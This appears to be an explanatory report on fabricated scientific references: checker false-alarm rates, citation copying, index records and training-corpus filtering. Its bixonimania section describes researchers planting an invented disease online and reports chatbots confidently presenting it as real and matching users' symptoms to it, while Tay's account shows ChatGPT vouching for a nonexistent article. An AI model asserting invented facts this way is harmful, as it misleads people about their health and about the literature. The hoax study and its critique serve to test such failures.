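Even a much better checker would raise mostly false alarms, because fabricated references are rare. Suppose a checker catches 95 percent of fabricated references and wrongly flags only 2 percent of genuine ones. If 0.3 percent of references are fabricated, roughly the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers, then a set of 10,000 contains 30 fabricated references and 9,970 genuine ones. The checker would correctly flag about 28 fabricated references and wrongly flag about 199 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be right.

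The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of references that are fabricated, s is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags. When p is small, f has to be about as small before even half of the alarms are right. In this example, that means a false alarm rate of about 0.3 percent, far below the rates of the checkers in the table. With CiteAudit's results on manuscripts, the formula gives about one correct alarm in 19.

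This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many fakes. In the CiteAudit manuscript set, 14 percent of the references are fake, and three quarters of the program's alarms are correct. Kim and colleagues calculated that if 2 percent of references were hallucinated, one in every six to ten alarms from the best model they tested would be correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the worst. Since 2 percent is several times the rate in most published papers, the share of correct alarms would usually be even lower in practice.

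At 50 references per paper, the 10,000 references in this example come from 200 papers, so the checker raises about one false alarm per paper. If the errors are independent, 64 percent of papers with no fabricated references would get at least one false alarm.

A checker is still useful for screening. Someone looking for the fabricated references in those 200 papers has to look up about 228 references instead of 10,000, and will miss only one or two. But an editor who rejected papers based only on the checker's flags would mostly be rejecting the work of honest authors.

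### What reviewers do with a flag

Conferences that reject papers over hallucinated references first have people check the references that software flags. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) reported that its checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to non-English papers when authors had translated the titles into English. At least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which presents another checker, draws part of its test set from 647 submissions that ICLR rejected for fabricated references. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, also had experts confirm every flag before it rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted.

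GPTZero scanned 300 of the ICLR submissions and flagged 90, and human checkers confirmed 50 of those. That confirmation rate is far better than one in eight, but it is based on papers rather than references, and fabrications were evidently common in this sample, affecting at least one paper in six.

Reviewers could save time by starting with papers that have several flags. This would have worked well for İlter's surveys, where two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references, but badly for Xu and colleagues' sample, where nearly nine out of ten affected papers had only one invalid reference.

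Human checking has limits too. A reviewer who has confirmed seven real references may check the eighth less carefully, and one who searches the same databases as the program may miss the same obscure report. Asking the author for a copy of the cited work would often be a faster way to establish whether it exists.

### When the databases contain the fabrication

Checkers depend on their databases containing only real works. A program like CiteVerifier accepts a reference once it finds a good enough match, so one false record can clear a fabricated title. CiteVerifier and CiteAudit both consult Google Scholar, where a fabricated title can have an entry only because other papers cite it. Such a title can get a perfect similarity score of 1.

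CiteAudit instructs its judging model to reject a match if the only evidence is an unrelated paper's bibliography. RefChecker requires its model to find a page dedicated to the work itself. These rules should help, provided that the model can tell a publisher's record from a page that an index generated automatically from a reference list.

CiteVerifier and CiteAudit both store the references they have accepted to avoid searching for them again, so a fabrication that passes once may pass in every later paper that cites it. CiteAudit also accepts close matches to its stored references without a new search, so a chimera might pass only because it closely resembles a real reference in the store.

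Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference as fabricated only if no database lists it or its details conflict with a record, and leaving other doubtful cases to a person. This is the best remedy for false alarms and protects authors who cite obscure works, but each additional database may contain a false record that makes a fabricated reference look real. A stricter checker could require a publisher's page or the journal's own table of contents, but it would flag more real works that are hard to find online.

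The fabricated references that checkers miss will also tend to be the most copied ones, because those are the most likely to have a record somewhere. The number of unmatched references could therefore level off or even fall while invented references keep spreading.

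## How copying and indexing make a fabrication look real

Repeated misprints show that authors copied references from one another's papers long before language models existed. *Read before you cite!*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, examined citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The paper had about 4,300 citations by late 2002, and 196 of them gave a wrong volume, page or year. Those 196 citations contained only 45 different errors, and the most common one appeared 78 times, which would be unlikely if all the authors had made their own mistakes.

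So it looks as though 151 of the 196 authors copied a reference that already contained the error. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave the other 45 the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had looked at the original. That gives

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

where D is the number of distinct misprints, T is the total number, and R is the share of citing authors who consulted the original or another trusted source. This is generous to the 45, because people can also make a new typing error while copying. A model that allows for this gives 0.22, and a further correction for the limited number of citations gives 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that only about 20 percent of citing authors read the original.

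Some of the repeats could be coincidences. The paper puts the chance of accidentally repeating someone's one-digit error in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That is far too low, because changing one digit out of four gives only 36 possible results. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, used a more realistic chance of 1 in 50. Coincidence would then explain only about four of the 78 appearances of the most common error.

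Other corrections matter more, such as allowing for authors who repeated their own misprints in later papers, which raises the estimate to 29 percent. The citation database also added errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the misprints in the original articles and found that 16 of the references were correct there. The estimate ranges from 11 to 58 percent across the twelve papers they studied. All twelve were well known, and authors probably find less famous papers directly more often. The model implies that about four in ten of the authors who cite a paper with ten citations have read it.

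Someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper. A person who read it years ago may well take the page numbers from another paper's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this is rare but admit that they can't rule it out. The misprints are therefore good evidence that authors copy references, but weaker evidence that they don't read the papers. This uncertainty doesn't apply to fabricated references, because nobody can have read a work that doesn't exist.

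### Two papers that never existed

Researchers were also citing nonexistent papers before chatbots. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) investigates "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. Kroonenberg saw the reference in an Elsevier journal's instructions for authors and thought a former colleague had written the article. He couldn't find it, because Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors the correct format. By October 2017, 398 papers in the citation database Web of Science had cited it.

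Nearly 90 percent of these were conference papers, most of them in Elsevier's Procedia series. Conference organizers gave authors a template with sample text for every section, including the fake reference. Some authors evidently typed their own references around it and forgot to delete it. Harzing looked at twelve of the most cited papers that contained it, and in nine it was the first or last item on the list, as one would expect of leftover text. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers had this mistake, but that still produced hundreds of citations.

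The template doesn't explain all the citations. About 40 of the citing papers appeared in established journals, and some cited the article to support statements about semiconductors or blood pressure. Harzing suspected that a bug in the typesetting software caused these errors, which numbered references make harder to spot. Two years later, in *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), she still described the bug as only a possibility.

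An older case is closer to what language models do. In *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote*, Dubin (2004) found several papers citing "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval", a 1975 overview that Salton, a pioneer of text search research, never published. He co-wrote two articles on indexing that year, one of them called "A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing", and people confused the two. Some of his own colleagues cited the nonexistent paper, and a few of the last articles that list Salton as a co-author cite it too.

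According to Dubin, researchers assumed Salton must have described the model in print around 1975, so a title that fitted this assumption seemed right. Hallucinated references are also convincing because they name the kind of paper that someone who knows the field would expect to exist.

### Through moderation and peer review

A hallucinated reference usually has to get past moderators or reviewers before other authors can copy it, and most do. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were therefore stopping some of the worst manuscripts, probably because of other faults. But because they accept far more manuscripts than they reject, 78.8 percent of the nonexistent references still get through.

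Journals remove few of the hallucinated references that pass moderation. Among bioRxiv preprints that a journal later published, 85.3 percent of such references survived into the published version. If this rate and the moderation rate applied to the same 100 hallucinated references, 79 would pass moderation and 67 would reach a journal. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different servers and fields. It also leaves out papers that journals rejected, so it can't show how often editors turn a paper down because of its references.

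Fabricated references can get past several reviewers. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, three to five experts had reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero found fabricated references.

Software that screens for plagiarism and AI-generated text can miss fabricated references because it examines a paper's wording, not whether the works it cites exist. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025) describes a paper in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* in which 5 of the 17 references don't appear to exist. One credits Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's cofounder, with a *Nature* article he never wrote. The journal's editor-in-chief, who is also the paper's last author, said the journal had checked the paper with two such programs and neither had found anything. He added that two of the authors had used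 ChatGPT to check the references, which had "caused issues".

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7 percent said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80 percent had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 41.5 percent paste ready-made reference records into their papers without checking them. Most respondents (72.6 percent) get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and 4.8 percent copy them from other papers.

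These are small numbers, and people may not be honest about careless habits. Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted invalid references significantly more often, but the survey they describe only covered habits and opinions, so it can't support that claim. If the answers about the "Cite" button are roughly right, copying has changed since Simkin and Roychowdhury's study. An error no longer has to pass from one reference list to the next, because many authors can copy it from the same index, much as conference authors copied the fake reference from the Elsevier template.

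### How an index lists a paper that doesn't exist

The librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that a citation index collects papers, extracts their reference lists and tries to match each reference to a work it already holds. If Google Scholar finds no match, it can create a new record from the reference alone, with the label "CITATION" in front of the title. The record has no abstract and usually no link to the text, but it has a citation count.

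Google has good reason to create these records, because many represent real works that it can't read or doesn't index directly, such as print-only publications or Tay's own blog posts. But a fabricated reference can get the same kind of record. Tay suspects that several papers have to cite a work before Google Scholar creates a record for it, but he doesn't know the rule.

Two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to show only references that they can match to a work. This avoids false records, but if the matching is too loose, the index may link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title and add a false citation to that paper's count.

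False records were common in some citation data even before AI. Simkin and Roychowdhury analyzed what they thought were citations to more than 24,000 papers in the journal *Physical Review D*. They later found that 5,735 of the "papers", almost a quarter, were misprinted references.

Zhao and colleagues found that references backed only by a Google Scholar citation record have become much more common since 2024 in all four of their collections, though they show this in a chart without giving figures in the text. The rise doesn't show how much authors copy from one another, because the citation record looks the same whether two authors got an invented reference from a chatbot or one copied it from the other.

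This uncertainty affects even the best-known recent case, "Education Governance and Datafication", an article credited to the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. They never wrote it, but Google Scholar showed 43 citations to it when Tay looked it up. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarizes Williamson's attempt to trace them. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, which would suggest that a person made the original error, perhaps by merging two real works. But Tay warns that the dates may be wrong because these papers come from very poor sources.

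Chatbots may also have produced the reference many times. Such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords, according to a later study summarized in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* This one has a four-word title and two real authors who work on the subject, so a model could easily produce it more than once. In general, invented references seem to recur less than real ones. When Xu and colleagues repeated their prompts, the average recurrence score was at most 0.23 for invented references and up to 0.58 for real ones. But 0.23 is high enough that finding the same fake reference in several papers doesn't prove copying.

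Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article. It confidently replied that the article existed and gave as its source a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the article as fake because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors had exposed it. Web search therefore helped only when someone had published a correction and the chatbot found it.

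### The reference cited 220 times

The most repeated bad reference in the conference papers that Xu and colleagues studied is "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". It appears in 16 of the papers and has 220 citations in Google Scholar. The work is real, but its correct title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review, gives the wrong title, which they think may have caused the error.

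The work is a useful example of how an error spreads, but it isn't fabricated. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper about software for checking scientific writing, nevertheless cites the study as documenting "the same fabricated citation in 16 independent papers".

Xu and colleagues list nine other repeated references without saying which are fabricated, and several seem to be real. "Reduction of a Game with Complete Memory to a Matrix Game", which appears in seven papers, is apparently the English title of a 1962 Soviet article by Romanovskii. "Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimising the Description Length of the Weights", which appears in three, is almost exactly the title of a 1993 paper by Hinton and van Camp. These look more like database gaps or small title errors than fabrications.

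One reference outside this list is harder to classify. A 2024 security paper cites a 2018 article on using thermal maps to detect hardware tampering, but the article can be found only as a citation record in Google Scholar. Its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the same group of researchers keeps citing it. Xu and colleagues suggest it may be an internal paper that outsiders can't see.

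The study's clearest example of an invented reference, a paper on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson", isn't among the repeated references. The study therefore shows that bad references spread, but not that references invented by language models have spread in the same way.

### How far copying can carry a fabrication

A simple model shows why the rate of copying matters so much. Suppose that each printed instance of a fabricated reference leads, on average, to m further ones. The original leads to m copies, these lead to m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

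1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

The total is 2 when m = 0.5, 10 when m = 0.9 and 20 when m = 0.95, so small changes in m have a large effect when m is near 1. If m is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the number of instances can keep growing until something such as publicity or better checking lowers m.

The number of copies would vary widely around the average. If authors copy independently of one another, about 61 percent of fabricated references would never be copied at m = 0.5, and 41 percent would still never be copied at m = 0.9. A few references would account for most of the copies.

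Simkin and Roychowdhury use a similar model for ordinary references. They assume that about a tenth of a paper's references are to work from the previous year, and that the author copies the rest from that year's reference lists. Each citation then leads to about 0.9 citations the following year. This figure rises to 0.945 if the total number of references in the literature grows by 5 percent a year, and would exceed 1 if growth were above about 11 percent.

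A fabricated reference should be copied somewhat less often than a real one, because some authors will look for the work and drop the reference when they can't find it. If only a fifth of authors do this, m falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the expected total falls from 10 to about 3.6. But if those authors search Google Scholar and accept a citation-only record as proof that the work exists, m goes back up to 0.9.

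The misprint data also give a rough value for m. In this model, the average misprint appears 1/(1 − m) times, so m = 1 − D/T. This value is 0.77 for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper and ranges from 0.42 to 0.88 across the twelve papers. These values are probably too high for a typical hallucinated reference, because the misprints spread through citations of famous papers that people wanted to cite anyway, and a hallucinated reference has no real paper to attract readers.

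Nobody seems to have measured m for hallucinated references, and the available data are consistent with almost any value. The ten repeated references that Xu and colleagues list appear 48 times in total, so at least 38 of their 739 invalid references repeat another one, which would put m at about 0.05. But some of the ten are real works, and the eight conferences cover only a small part of the literature. For example, their papers contain 16 of the 220 AugMix citations. If all 43 citations of "Education Governance and Datafication" had come from a single original, m would be about 0.98, but that case is well known because it has so many citations, so it can't be typical.

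The estimate is even harder to make when chatbots invent the same reference repeatedly. If they give it to s authors independently, the expected total number of citations is s/(1 − m), so a fake reference could collect dozens of citations even if authors rarely copied it from one another.

The 4,046 fabricated references in the Lancet audit would be a good starting point for measuring m. Researchers could search later papers for each reference and check whether the papers that repeat it also cite an earlier paper that contains it. They should also ask several chatbots for references on the same topics, with web search turned off, to see how often the same fakes appear without copying.

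## An invented disease repeated by chatbots

The spread of a fabricated term is easier to trace when its origin is known, as it is for bixonimania. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented the condition, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. They put four short texts about it online. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she wanted a teaching example because few of her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, understood where language models get their text.

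### Four texts and their dates

The first text was a post on the blogging site Medium, dated 16 March 2024 and titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" A second post was online by 30 March, if the access date in a hoax paper's reference list is accurate.

The team also submitted two papers to Preprints.org. Preprints.org received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and posted it the next day. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), which describes a clinical trial, appeared on 6 May, two days after submission.

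Anyone who reads either paper in full will see that it is a joke. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* reports an accuracy of 92 percent and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The trial in *Bixonimania* recruited "fifty made-up individuals". Both papers thank the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in The Simpsons, for funding. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser". Osmanovic Thunström chose the ending "-mania" because it is a psychiatric term that no eye disease would have in its name.

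The hoax is much less obvious in the abstracts. The first contains no jokes, and its main clue is that it gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is actually green to red. The second mentions skin types "Q and Z" on a scale that runs from I to VI, and its title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". A dermatologist should notice these clues, but neither abstract states that the disease is invented. A person or program that read only the abstract could miss the hoax.

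### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several chatbot answers from April 2024 that Nature had reported. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions named the disease, and others described discolored eyelids and blue light.

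Only details that the question didn't supply can show that a chatbot had encountered the hoax. Asking about bixonimania by name suggests that it exists, so a model that had never encountered the word could still agree that it was intriguing and rare. Gemini's answer is better evidence, provided that the question didn't mention blue light, because nobody would guess that cause from the name. If the question did describe the blue light, the evidence would be that Gemini supplied the name.

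The most convincing detail comes from the search engine Perplexity. According to La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026), it answered that the disease might affect one person in 90,000. That is the figure in the first preprint, and it is too arbitrary to be a coincidence. (Perplexity may have found it in the blog post about how many people suffer from bixonimania.)

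According to Osmanovic Thunström, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies when she described pink eyelids. They suggested hyperpigmentation and eventually bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and described the invented disease almost completely, including long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses.

Some retellings are more dramatic. The headline of *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, on a website for nurses, says that ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but nobody seems to have counted the diagnoses. A viral thread raised the number to 40 million people. The newsletter aicentral, in *Bixonimania*, traced that figure to OpenAI's estimate of how much ChatGPT's users ask about health each day, which is unrelated to this disease.

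### Retrieval or training?

Osmanovic Thunström says bixonimania's route to the chatbots began with Common Crawl. The dates make this very unlikely for the first answers. All the April answers came before the second preprint, and the first preprint was online for less than five days that month. Any answer before 26 April could have drawn only on the blog posts.

The first post appeared at most 45 days before the end of April, and developers usually need many months to turn newly crawled pages into a released model. Osmanovic Thunström says she noticed "immediately" that the chatbots had picked up the blogs, which is hard to explain unless they were retrieving the posts from the web as they answered.

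She also mentions that chatbots take real-time information from the internet. But the training explanation has persisted. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), which a language model wrote for the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the answers directly to the chatbots' "training data and response generation processes".

Later models are a different matter, because the four texts stayed online for about two years and could easily have entered a training corpus. One can separate the two routes by varying both the model and its access to search:

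| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| **Training ended before March 2024** | The model can't know the term, so any description is a guess | Details from the hoax come from retrieval |
| **Training ended later** | Details from the hoax suggest learning | Details could come from either route |

The top left cell shows how much a model makes up when asked about a disease that wasn't in its training data. Researchers should also ask about a control, another made-up disease that has never appeared online. If a newer model describes both diseases with equal confidence, its answer about bixonimania isn't evidence that it learned from the hoax. Only details that match the hoax and weren't in the question are evidence of that.

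Another test is to remove the pages and ask the chatbots again. Answers retrieved from the web should disappear once search engines drop the pages, while answers learned in training should remain. Preprints.org withdrew the trial paper on 10 April 2026, and by 13 April the other preprint and the blog posts were gone too, according to L'Indipendente's *Bixonimania la malattia inesistente* (2026). But Nature had published its report on 7 April, and by the time the hoax pages disappeared, the web was filling up with articles that described the same disease and explained that it was fake. The team could have run the test properly if it had quietly removed the pages a few months earlier.

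The answers from 2026 are inconclusive. Shortly before Nature's report, ChatGPT described bixonimania to the journal as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it said the disease was real, according to Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The search results may have changed, OpenAI may have updated the product, or the difference may have been chance, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

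In other answers, Copilot said that bixonimania was not yet a widely recognized diagnosis, and Perplexity called it an emerging term. Both answers leave open the possibility that doctors will recognize the disease later, so they are hardly corrections, although La Nación presents them as a sign of growing skepticism.

The team doesn't seem to have published a paper or protocol, and press reports don't describe a control or give the number of questions, the exact model versions, or the share of answers that mentioned the disease. The experiment therefore shows that several chatbots repeated the hoax at least sometimes, but not how often an ordinary user would have seen it.

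Bixonimania was also an easy case because nobody had used the word before, so a search for it could return only the team's own pages. A false claim about a real disease would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages, so the hoax's success is weak evidence of how well such a claim would spread.

### The journal article

The invented disease from the trial preprint appeared in a journal article within seven months. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients in India with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. Their article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, was published on 27 November 2024 in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal owned by Springer Nature. It calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and says that research on the mechanism is underway.

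The preprint existed and the reference gives its title, authors and web address correctly, so this is not a hallucinated reference. Everything in the sentence could have come from the abstract, which calls for further research on the mechanism. The citing authors probably didn't read much further, or they would have come across the made-up participants. The preprint also describes pink eyelids, while their article is about brown ones. A chatbot may have suggested the reference, but there is no direct evidence of that.

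Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more confident, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the disease. This is plausible for chatbots that search the web, and Perplexity used the same adjective, "emerging", as Banchhor and colleagues. But the word is common in medicine, and the coverage includes no comparison of answers from before and after November 2024.

After Nature contacted Cureus, the journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. The editor-in-chief's notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the retraction to "three irrelevant references", one of them to a fictitious disease, and says the staff no longer trusted the article's "accuracy or provenance". The authors disagree with the decision.

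They have a point, since their measurements don't depend on the sentence about bixonimania. But the article has only 13 references, and three irrelevant ones are hard to explain as a single slip. The notice doesn't identify the other two. One may be a history of the concept of stress, which the article cites for a statement about hormone levels in Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder.

### Does debunking correct the models?

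Most text that contains the word "bixonimania" now also explains that the disease is fake, and the term has a Wikipedia article. Chatbots that search the web should quickly stop treating the disease as real, because a search for the name now brings up the debunking.

The effect on model training is less certain. Before April 2026 the word appeared on only a handful of pages, and a model could easily have trained on all of them without learning it. The debunking has since put the word in news reports in several languages, so future models are much more likely to learn it, whether or not they also learn that the disease is invented.

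Most of these reports use "bixonimania" close to "fake" or "invented", so training on them should teach a model to describe the disease that way. However, the reports also repeat the symptoms and the supposed cause, sometimes in sentences that don't include the correction. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* has a photo with the caption "Damn! It looks like I've got bixonimania!" The joke is obvious under that headline, but developers often split documents into pieces for training, and those who build image models collect pictures and captions without the article.

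A model could therefore identify bixonimania as fake when asked "What is bixonimania?" but present it as real when asked about pink eyelids and screens. The name in the first question leads directly to the debunking. With the second question, the model has to recall the name itself and then recall that the disease is fake. A small model with unreliable recall might manage only the first step.

The debunking texts probably help large models on balance, because they far outnumber the four original texts and usually put the main fact in the headline. Nobody seems to have tested this on the models of late 2026. A test could ask both kinds of question, with search off, of a model whose training ended in early 2026 and of its successor. The successor might do better only because it is a better model, so the test would also need a second planted term that nobody had exposed.

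### Was it right to plant it?

Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. They chose a mild condition with a silly name, filled the papers with clues and didn't run a mass campaign. N1's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she told American media she wanted to show how people have forgotten to be skeptical, not just to mock AI. She also warns that others could use the same method maliciously, which is a good argument for exposing the weakness openly.

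The OECD's incident entry describes the experiment as low risk by design, but still classifies the chatbots' answers as harm because they could cause anxiety or lead people to take the wrong action. It doesn't identify anyone who was hurt, but someone could be. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* claims that doctors often confuse the disease with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Someone with conjunctivitis who got this advice from a chatbot might buy the glasses and wait, even though conjunctivitis can be infectious and sometimes needs treatment.

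The timing is harder to defend. Chatbots were already repeating the term in April 2024, so the team had its main result before it posted the second preprint in May. Banchhor and colleagues cited the second preprint. Their citation showed that a fabrication could get into a journal, which the blog posts alone might not have shown. But the preprint also misled people who had not agreed to take part, and it stayed online for 16 months after the article citing it appeared.

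A similar experiment could use a term that nobody would act on, such as the name of a fictitious beetle or minor medieval poet. Before posting anything, the team could deposit a sealed protocol listing the questions and a removal date. They could then tell the preprint server as soon as the first chatbot repeated the term. Such a term would be less memorable than a fake disease but would test retrieval and training just as well.

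## How much fabricated text reaches training corpora and what models learn from it

Developers discard most web pages when they prepare a training corpus, so a model can learn a term like "bixonimania" only if a page containing it is kept. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model whose developers published its training data, describes reducing 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl to 9.7 billion. Developers filter pages by language, length, formatting and repetition, but the published recipes include no check of whether a page is true.

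### From web page to training text

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they built FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They used software to extract the main text of each page, without menus and similar clutter, then discarded adult sites, pages that didn't seem to be in English, and pages that failed general tests of quality and repetition. These filters left about 36 trillion tokens.

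Next the team removed near-duplicates. A program lists every run of five consecutive words in a document and condenses the list into 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. For any one number, the chance that two documents agree equals their similarity s, the share of five-word runs they have in common. The program treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group, so

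probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This gives 77 percent for documents that share three quarters of their runs, and 5 percent for documents that share half. Two papers with the same fabricated reference usually share far less, so the corpus keeps both. The step also does little against paraphrasing software, which plagiarism checkers struggle with for the same reason. Replacing every fifth word leaves no five-word run intact, so a corpus can contain both an original abstract and its tortured copy.

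Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates from FineWeb only within each snapshot. When they removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, 4 trillion tokens remained, and test models trained on them did little better than models trained on data with no duplicates removed. Treating the snapshots separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. The two totals suggest that about five copies of the average passage remained. A page that stayed online unchanged for years could be in FineWeb dozens of times.

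The last filters mostly check layout. For example, they drop a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end with punctuation, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. They also drop pages containing the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", which is about the closest the process comes to filtering out meaningless text. A journal article with one invented reference among fifty would pass these tests, though a bare list of references might not.

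Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates more strictly from its training corpus, Dolma 3. They deduplicated pages across all snapshots, keeping the most recent version of each. They then cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 500 characters of English), leaving at least one copy. A reference copied from paper to paper is usually too short for this rule, at perhaps 200 characters. A block of three or four references copied in the same order would be long enough, and the corpus might then contain it only once.

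The developers also scored pages with a quality classifier, a program that learns from examples of good and poor text. The good examples included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of ChatGPT conversations. The classifier therefore probably scores chatbot prose highly, and it can't lower a fluent page's score for describing a disease that doesn't exist.

### Scientific papers

Many corpora also include papers that developers collected separately from web pages. *peS2o* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) describes a collection of about 39 million documents, of which about 8 million are full papers and the rest are titles and abstracts. *Dolma* (2024), the predecessor of Dolma 3, includes peS2o unchanged.

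peS2o's rules would stop only some fabrications. It excludes papers published before 1970, because scans of them often contain errors that software can't repair. That rules out the 1959 article with the misread columns, but not the Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Another rule removes sections of improbable words, but it scores each word separately by how common it is on the web, so it can't detect that "arbitrary timberland" is nonsense when both words are ordinary. The programs that look for unlisted tortured phrases avoid this problem by scoring words in context.

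The most important peS2o rule for hallucinated references is that the corpus leaves out reference lists. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 3,001 peS2o papers and found reference lists in only 3. The full papers in peS2o's training set also all predate December 2022, so hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT to write them.

Newer corpora are more exposed. Olmo 3's developers replaced peS2o with their own crawl of 238 million PDFs, dated up to December 2024, and kept just over 100 million after filtering. They removed documents such as those that contained private information or consisted largely of tables or numbers, but they describe no step that removes reference lists. *SciLaD* (2025), another large scientific dataset, also keeps references in the text. Olmo 3's final mix includes most of the academic documents that passed filtering (83.8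 million), but only about a third of the available web pages (3.15 billion of 9.67 billion).

Some developers now use language models to clean training text. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) includes a prompt for deleting irrelevant material from scanned papers and correcting obvious scanning errors. A capable model would probably detect that two columns had run together. But it might also replace a rare genuine term with a common one, or leave "vegetative electron microscopy" unchanged because it had learned the phrase from its own training data.

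Other checks concern legibility. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that remove scanned pages that are blank, faded or low in content. One filter finds 96.5 percent of the bad pages and wrongly removes 0.06 percent of clean ones. Fabricated terms usually appear on legible pages, so these filters would miss most of them.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Web text has also changed since developers built these corpora. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to January 2019, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of text.

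AI detectors make many mistakes, so the share of pages they flag can't be taken at face value. Visokay and colleagues used snapshots from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, to estimate how often the detectors flag human writing. Texts of known origin showed how much AI writing the detectors miss. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of AI text caught − false alarm rate)

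If a detector flags 3 percent of pages from 2019, 80 percent of AI-written test pages, and 20 percent of today's pages, the true share of AI-written pages today is (0.20 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or about 22 percent. The actual model combines two detectors and lets their error rates vary with features such as language and page length.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
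|---|---|
| All | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

A site is central if many other well-connected sites link to it. Nearly four fifths of the increase since 2021 comes from the two least central of six groups, which are mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the previous two years.

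These figures do not show how much of the web is false. A page counts even if a person wrote it and asked a chatbot to improve the grammar. Text can also be full of fabrications without a language model having written any of it. Most of the tortured phrases came from synonym software, and a mistyped Farsi letter probably produced the nonsense microscope term.

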